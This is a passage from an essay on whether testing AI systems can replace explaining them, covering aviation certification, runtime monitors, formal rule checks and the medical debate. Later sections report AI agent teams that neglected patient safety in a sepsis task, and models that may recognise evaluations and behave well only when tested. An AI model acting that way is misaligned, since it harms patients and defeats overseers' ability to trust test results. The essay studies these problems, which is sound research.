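An engineer could cut such a network between any two layers, and each half would have inputs and outputs but no specification. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors in the final recommendation, so a layer can output any numbers that later layers can use. A second training run from different starting weights might produce equally good referrals with quite different intermediate numbers. If an engineer records the tenth layer's output for a particular scan, there is no right answer to compare it with. The layer therefore has no error rate, and the rule for adding up error rates can't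 be applied.

Full access to the weights does not solve this, because an inspector could confirm that a network does every multiplication correctly even if it gets half its referrals wrong.

Repairs are harder for the same reason. If the hospital started using a new scanner, engineers would not know which layers to retrain. They would probably need scans from the new machine with known referral decisions, and the hospital can establish those decisions only by following up its patients. Engineers could instead build a converter that makes the new scans look like the old ones, but the converter would be a new component with its own specification.

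Researchers who analyse a network's internals sometimes find a direction that tracks a recognisable concept, but training did not require the network to represent it accurately or use it. Developers who want components they can test usually have to create them before training, as De Fauw and colleagues did with the tissue map, and pay specialists to label the intermediate results. A bank that uses a language model can similarly split the job into separate requests. One request could extract the applicant's income and debts, which staff can check against the documents, and an ordinary formula could then apply the repayment limit.

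### Learned components in aircraft

Because no one can test for three billion hours, aviation relies heavily on evidence about how a component was built. For conventional software, engineers trace each aircraft requirement down to system requirements, then software requirements, then code, and test at every level. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has said that machine learning disrupts this approach. According to its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, systems that get their abilities by learning instead of design lack the engineering principles that normally guide the process.

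In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) explain when requirements can't be traced to a component's inputs. A requirement for a component that uses airspeed, altitude and temperature can refer directly to those inputs. But no one can write a list of conditions on individual pixels that defines a runway. The training images take the place of the detailed requirements, so engineers have to validate the images too.

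#### The evidence

The report covers networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. For a network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands, for example, the engineers define its operating domain, the range of conditions it must handle, such as distance, weather and time of day. They show that the images cover this domain in realistic proportions, including its extremes. They also show that regions labelled as runways contain runways and that the training process never had access to the test images.

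Engineers test the network after training, and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change how it behaves. Flaherty calls this a W-shaped process. The conventional V-shaped process goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests, and the W adds checks on the data and the training in between. Graphics chips, which run most large networks, can be hard to validate because their makers release a new design about every 18 months and treat much of the documentation as a trade secret. Current advice is therefore to use chips whose programming engineers can document fully.

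The last step is to test the component inside the larger system. Agogino and colleagues say that random tests may be enough where a failure would do little harm, but not for a well-trained component in a more critical role, because such tests will seldom hit its weak points. One alternative, adaptive stress testing, uses machine learning to search a simulator for disturbances that make the system fail. It can find failures that random tests would miss, but it does not show how often those failures would happen in service, because the search is designed to find unusual conditions.

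#### Monitors and backups

Engineers can also surround a learned component with parts they trust more. A monitor checks the component's inputs and outputs during flight, and a switch hands control to a conventional backup if they look wrong. For the runway finder, the monitor might compare the runway's apparent position with the position expected from satellite navigation.

If the network is wrong in one landing in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors, an undetected error happens once in ten million landings. Establishing the monitor's miss rate is easier than testing for ten million landings, but by the same rule of 3/n, the monitor would still have to catch about 3,000 errors in a row. Those errors would also have to be representative of the ones the network makes in service. The backup must also work at the moment of the switch, which could be seconds before touchdown.

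Agogino and colleagues do not say how much of this evidence is enough for a component of a given importance. They also note that the usual measures of a model's performance are hard to translate into safety targets. For instance, an average error rate over a set of images does not show whether errors are isolated or persist through an entire approach.

#### The rules in 2026

Regulators have not settled these questions either. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on "learning assurance" for systems that assist people or share tasks with them. It proposed its first detailed rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet issued its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

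In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says applicants should provide evidence in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need approval. EASA also expects explanations suited to the situation, so it treats validation and explanation as complementary. In June 2026 it released draft guidance on more advanced automation, in which the human operator may be far away or absent.

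SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish ED-324, their industry standard for learned components, in June 2026, but the web page of EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The draft covers only supervised models that do not keep learning in use, and only up to assurance level C, on a scale where level A is for components whose failure could be catastrophic. Research now addresses level A, as the title of the FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) indicates, but there is no agreed standard for it yet. Certifiers in other industries have also been cautious. The procedure in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* applies only to low-risk uses.

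### Checking decision rules by machine

Some components consist of written rules, and a computer can check certain properties of these rules before anyone runs a test case. Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) propose doing this for medical decisions in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*. They contrast the usual way of building trust, which is to explain decisions so that people understand them, with writing formal rules and validating them, and they see the two as compatible.

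One example is a set of rules that searches a person's genome for variants (differences from a reference genome) that might cause disease. Each piece of evidence carries labels for its purpose, its field of knowledge, its biological scale and the method that produced it. The people who write the rules also state which kinds of evidence each rule may use, and a program checks the labels against those statements. If someone changes a rule to use a measurement of the whole gene where it should use evidence about a single variant, the check fails before the system processes any variants.

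The rules run in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides the outcome, so the system can show exactly how it reached each decision. In a condensed version of one decision record, the first 13 rules don't apply to a variant because its data are not of poor quality, it is not common in the population, trusted sources have not classed it as harmless, and so on. The 14th rule selects it because of how it combines with another variant in the same gene. The rules selected 55 of the 5,628,753 variants in a benchmark dataset.

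This is a proof of concept that has not yet run in a live clinic. The check also covers only the kind of evidence a rule uses. For example, a rule that rejects common variants should set the limit at 1% of gene copies in the population. If someone typed 10% by mistake, the rule would still pass because it uses the right kind of evidence. Finding the error would require testing the rule on variants whose status is known, or a reader noticing the wrong number.

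A bank could use the same technique to forbid any rule that refuses a loan based on location. The program would reject a rule that mentioned postcodes, whether a person or a language model had written it. But suppose the bank permits a credit score from a black-box model as an input and labels the score "financial history". The program would accept a rule that used the score, even if the model had calculated it partly from the applicant's postcode.

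## Whether validation can replace explanation

A bank can test how often its loan system makes mistakes and still be unable to say why the system refused a particular applicant. Some philosophers and doctors think good test results make such explanations unnecessary. The debate is most developed in medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments that no one could explain.

### The case for replacement

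Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, although its mechanism remains uncertain. In a 2019 essay, the philosopher Alex London argued that medical decisions often rest on observed results rather than on a theory of causes, and that doctors should judge black-box models by their results too. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable, and identifies London as a figurehead of those who say it doesn't.

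London also warned that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. A doctor who insists on a convincing explanation could likewise choose a model that has one over a model with better results.

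Durán and Jongsma (2021) gave this position a more general basis. They argued that people are justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it, even if no one can follow that process. Evidence of reliability includes tests, a record of successful use and expert judgement. They added that a justified belief is not enough reason to act, because doctors still have to work out what is best for the patient.

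Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) considered existing explanation methods too unreliable for decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

Blackman and Veerapen, who largely agree, also argue mathematically that because explainable models are a subset of all possible models, the best explainable model can equal but never beat the best model overall. That is true, but it is little help in judging the models a hospital can get. Choosing an explainable model may not reduce accuracy, as Rudin argues is often the case, and developers who can read a model may find mistakes and end up with a better one.

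A more accurate model also does no good if doctors ignore it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice" by noting that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, a black box in 92% and an interpretable model in 90%. If half the doctors follow the black box and the rest ignore it, they are right in 86% of cases on average. If nine in ten follow the interpretable model, they are right in 89%. Whether real doctors behave like this needs to be tested, and the stock allocators at Tapestry did the opposite when they felt very uncertain.

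### Validating the components

People who say that validation can replace explanation may mean validating the whole system or validating its components. The comparison with medicines supports the claim only for whole systems. In a drug trial, researchers give people the complete medicine and record what happens to them, and no one would approve a medicine just because each ingredient had passed a separate test.

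A system can lack a desirable property that each of its components has. Suppose a bank checks each loan application for fraud and then for affordability, and wants to treat two groups of applicants equally. When the bank tests the checks separately on the same 100 people from each group, the fraud check passes 80 from each group and the affordability check passes 50. In group A, everyone who passes the affordability check also passes the fraud check, so 50 people get loans. In group B, the 20 people who fail the fraud check all pass the affordability check, so only 30 get loans. The bank would see the gap if it tested the affordability check only on people who had passed the fraud check, but that would be a test of how the components work together.

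#### Well-behaved agents in a worse team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Developers mostly train and test these models one at a time. The researchers asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model from Anthropic.

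The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers had made the two goals incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching the 27 needed to meet the 95% target would cost at least $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

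Teams gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Neither tests of single agents nor a team's results on another task would have predicted these figures.

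The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether anyone in a run had done these three things. Diffusion of responsibility explained the news task results less well.

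Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the complete system and make one agent responsible for meeting it, with permission to change any file. This was better validation of the whole system, and it did not require anyone to explain the program's individual decisions.

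The study used only Claude models, and it didn't check every coder's part of the program against a precise specification, as aviation engineers would. Teams with better specifications might have done better. But "catches nearly all sepsis cases" is a claim about the complete program, so no test of a single part can establish it.

The people who use a model are also part of the system. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A hospital that has tested its doctors and its model separately still doesn't know how well the doctors will do with the model.

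### Validating the whole

Testing a complete system avoids these problems, but covers only the tested conditions. Blackman and Veerapen quote a publication about a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. The model outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. According to the same publication, the comparison with medicines fails here because the results of drug trials often carry over to ordinary practice, while a model can do badly at another hospital in the same city.

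Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can compare their patients with the people in the training data, and that a model with sensible explanations can still fail in a new place. They are right about the Thai hospital, because explanations of individual predictions would not have improved the photographs. A short trial in the clinic would have revealed the problem, just as tests with a new scanner revealed the weakness of the Moorfields retinal system. The case is a reason not to validate a model once and then use it everywhere, but it is not a reason to reject validation. Comparing patients with the training data is a weaker safeguard because it reveals only the differences that someone thinks to look for, and a doctor would probably compare ages but might not think of the lighting.

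#### Right answers for dangerous reasons

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is a harder case for supporters of validation, because it would have passed a test on held-out patients. London replied that the model correctly predicted the risk of death under the care patients normally received. The mistake would have been to use it for a different decision, whom to send home. On this view, hospitals should use a model only for the decision for which they have validated it.

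That is a good rule, but following it here would have meant sending some patients with asthma home to see what happened. People found the danger by reading the model, before anyone ran such a trial. Explanations can therefore help people decide which tests are safe to run, but only if the explanations are good. In the planted-cue experiments, heatmaps often failed to expose a false cue that no one already suspected.

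#### A system that may recognise a test

Testing is hardest when the system might behave differently because someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that there is a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they act on goals their developers did not intend. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

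METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the evidence will become less reassuring as models become more capable, even if test results stay the same.

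Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing 300 tests or three million would be little evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Good results from earlier models would add little, since those models might have recognised their tests too.

Researchers can investigate by looking inside the model. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that it recognized tests without saying so. These methods are too incomplete to replace testing, but they can show when a test result deserves less confidence. Good validation of advanced models therefore includes some understanding of their internals.

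Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR says the company made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version might have been too reassured.

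### What a test result leaves out

Even perfect knowledge of a system's error rate would not meet every need. If a bank establishes that 10% of its refusals are wrong, a refused applicant learns from that figure only that there is a one in ten chance of a mistake. An applicant whose records still show a debt they have paid off needs to know that the debt was the reason, and EU law gives many people a right to that kind of information.

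Some of the publications in Blackman and Veerapen's review reply that a fair procedure requires good reasons and a chance to challenge them, and that an institution can provide both without explaining its tools. Blackman and Veerapen add that when a person makes the decision with a model's help, that person can explain it. This works if the person really decides. A loan officer who almost always follows the model can still write a letter giving reasons for a refusal, but those reasons may have little to do with it. Blackman and Veerapen find the arguments about fairness and fundamental rights convincing against black boxes that decide on their own.

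#### Consent

Critics of black boxes argue that patients can't make a free choice unless they know which features influenced the recommendation. Their opponents reply that informed consent has never required an account of how a treatment works, only of its benefits and risks. Blackman and Veerapen point out that patients routinely consent to treatment for conditions with no known cause, and cite an estimate that as many as two in three patients have a symptom that never gets a biomedical explanation.

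For consent, the opponents have the better argument, because validation provides the figures a patient needs. But the patient also needs to know what the model is designed to achieve. If it recommends whichever treatment gives the longest expected survival, its recommendation may be wrong for someone who would rather spend less time in hospital. The model's specification should include this goal, so the doctor can tell the patient without explaining the computation.

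#### When doctor and model disagree

Contrary to another objection in the review, error rates give a doctor a rational way to settle a disagreement with a black box. Suppose a doctor is right for 80% of patients and a model for 90%, their errors are independent, and each has to answer yes or no. They disagree on 26 of every 100 patients. The model is right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in 8, so the doctor should follow the model if nothing else is known.

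That policy still gives the wrong answer in 31% of the disagreements. To do better, the doctor needs information about the particular patient, such as a test result that the model did not have. An explanation could help if it clearly showed that the model left this result out or relied on an outdated one, but many explanations do not make such errors easy to notice.

#### Responsibility

If a patient comes to harm, a doctor who followed an unexplained recommendation may struggle to defend the decision in court. Some writers reply that doctors already use MRI scans without fully understanding the machines. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison, since radiologists do understand the physics, and prefer to compare black boxes with clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in those guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors may depart from a guideline, and a court asks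 whether they acted reasonably given everything they knew about the patient. Test results can help show that relying on a model was reasonable.

The people who built the model may be responsible too. Lima and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap", in which no one has enough control over a self-learning system, or knows enough about it, to deserve the blame for what it does. Supporters of explainable AI hope that explanations will close this gap by allowing others to trace a decision back to people. Lima and colleagues fear that a system that explains itself may instead draw blame away from its developers, because people tend to blame whoever gives reasons for a harmful act.

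Institutions can settle part of this in advance. Some makers of self-driving cars, for example, have promised to accept responsibility for accidents their vehicles cause. When a court still needs to know what went wrong, one publication in the review argues that expert witnesses will probably need the training data, the test records and access to the model more than an automatically generated explanation. However, if the dispute is about whether the model used a patient's ethnicity, test records may not answer it, and the experts will have to rerun the model with that feature changed.

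### Whether validation wins acceptance

Validation could show that a model deserves acceptance and still fail to persuade anyone. For *In AI We Trust*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked 320 people online to rate two imaginary uses of AI, one to set a prison sentence and one to plan meals. The descriptions varied in seven ways, including whether people could examine the model to see why it made a decision and whether information about its training and testing would be available.

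Information about training and testing raised the average trustworthiness rating from 2.0 to 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 4. An interpretable model raised it from 2.1 to 2.4. The two effects are similar in size, though Ashoori and Weisz call interpretability the most important factor. In both cases the average stayed slightly below the midpoint of 2.5, so participants were still not convinced.

The trustworthiness scale may exaggerate the effect of training and testing information. One of its four items asked whether the decision maker needed more information about how the model was trained and tested, so people who had just read that this information would be available had a reason to answer differently. But ratings of the model's technical competence also rose, from 2.2 to 2.6, and they did not include that item.

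A more serious limitation is that participants saw no test results. The descriptions said that information about the data and the model's accuracy would be provided but did not include it, so a model with terrible accuracy would have gained just as much trust. Ashoori and Weisz therefore measured how the promise of openness affects trust, not how test results affect it. The emergency physicians at Duke wanted actual results and asked how Sepsis Watch's warnings had turned out.

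Most people can't evaluate such evidence themselves, so they may rely on someone else. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* proposes that independent certifiers inspect machine learning applications, partly to increase public acceptance. It accepts that people then have to trust the certifier's competence and judgement. Certification makes acceptance more deserved only if the certifier would refuse to certify a bad model.

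#### Showing each component's verdict

An organisation might instead try to win acceptance by showing users each component's output. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person considered 16 real listings with advice from a language model that was correct on 75% of them. Everyone saw the model's overall verdict, and half also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications.

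| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Right advice followed when the separate verdicts agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice overruled when they agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Right advice followed when they disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong advice overruled when they disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

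The separate verdicts made participants more likely to follow the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by about 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Any gain came from following a model that was usually right, since participants did not get better at spotting its mistakes.

The whole effect came from listings whose photographs and specifications led to the same verdict. People treated this agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the model was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, people behaved much as they did when they saw no verdicts.

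Disagreement might be a useful warning in a real system if it predicts errors and users know that it does. The participants could not learn this, because no one told them afterwards whether they had been right. The same language model also produced all three verdicts in separate requests, and it based the overall verdict directly on the photographs and specifications rather than on the two separate verdicts. Two verdicts from one model can easily share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

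The participants saw what each component concluded but not how often it was right. An experiment that also showed them each component's test record would better test whether component validation can win deserved acceptance. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they disagree, which would at least avoid the false reassurance.

### Which purposes need which

Whether validation is enough depends on the purpose.

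| Purpose | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a hospital or bank should use a model | Validation of the whole system on site, including the staff who will use it | Results depend on local equipment, people and working habits |
| Consenting to a treatment | Validation, and a statement of the model's goal | Patients have to weigh benefits and risks against what they care about |
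| Contesting a decision | An explanation of that decision | An error rate is the same for everyone |
| Deciding whether to follow one piece of advice | Both, if the explanation makes the answer easy to check | The test record gives the odds, and facts about the case can reveal an exception |
| Finding and repairing faults | Both | Tests can reveal that something is wrong, and explanations can suggest where, or reveal a danger that is unsafe to test |
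| Ruling out hidden misbehaviour in advanced models | Both, and current methods are not yet enough | A model may recognise a test, and researchers understand only part of what happens inside it |

Explanations need validation too. If a bank tells refused applicants that lower debt would have led to approval, it can rerun the model on a sample of their applications with the debt reduced and count how often it then approves them. A regulator could require the bank to publish that figure alongside the model's error rate.
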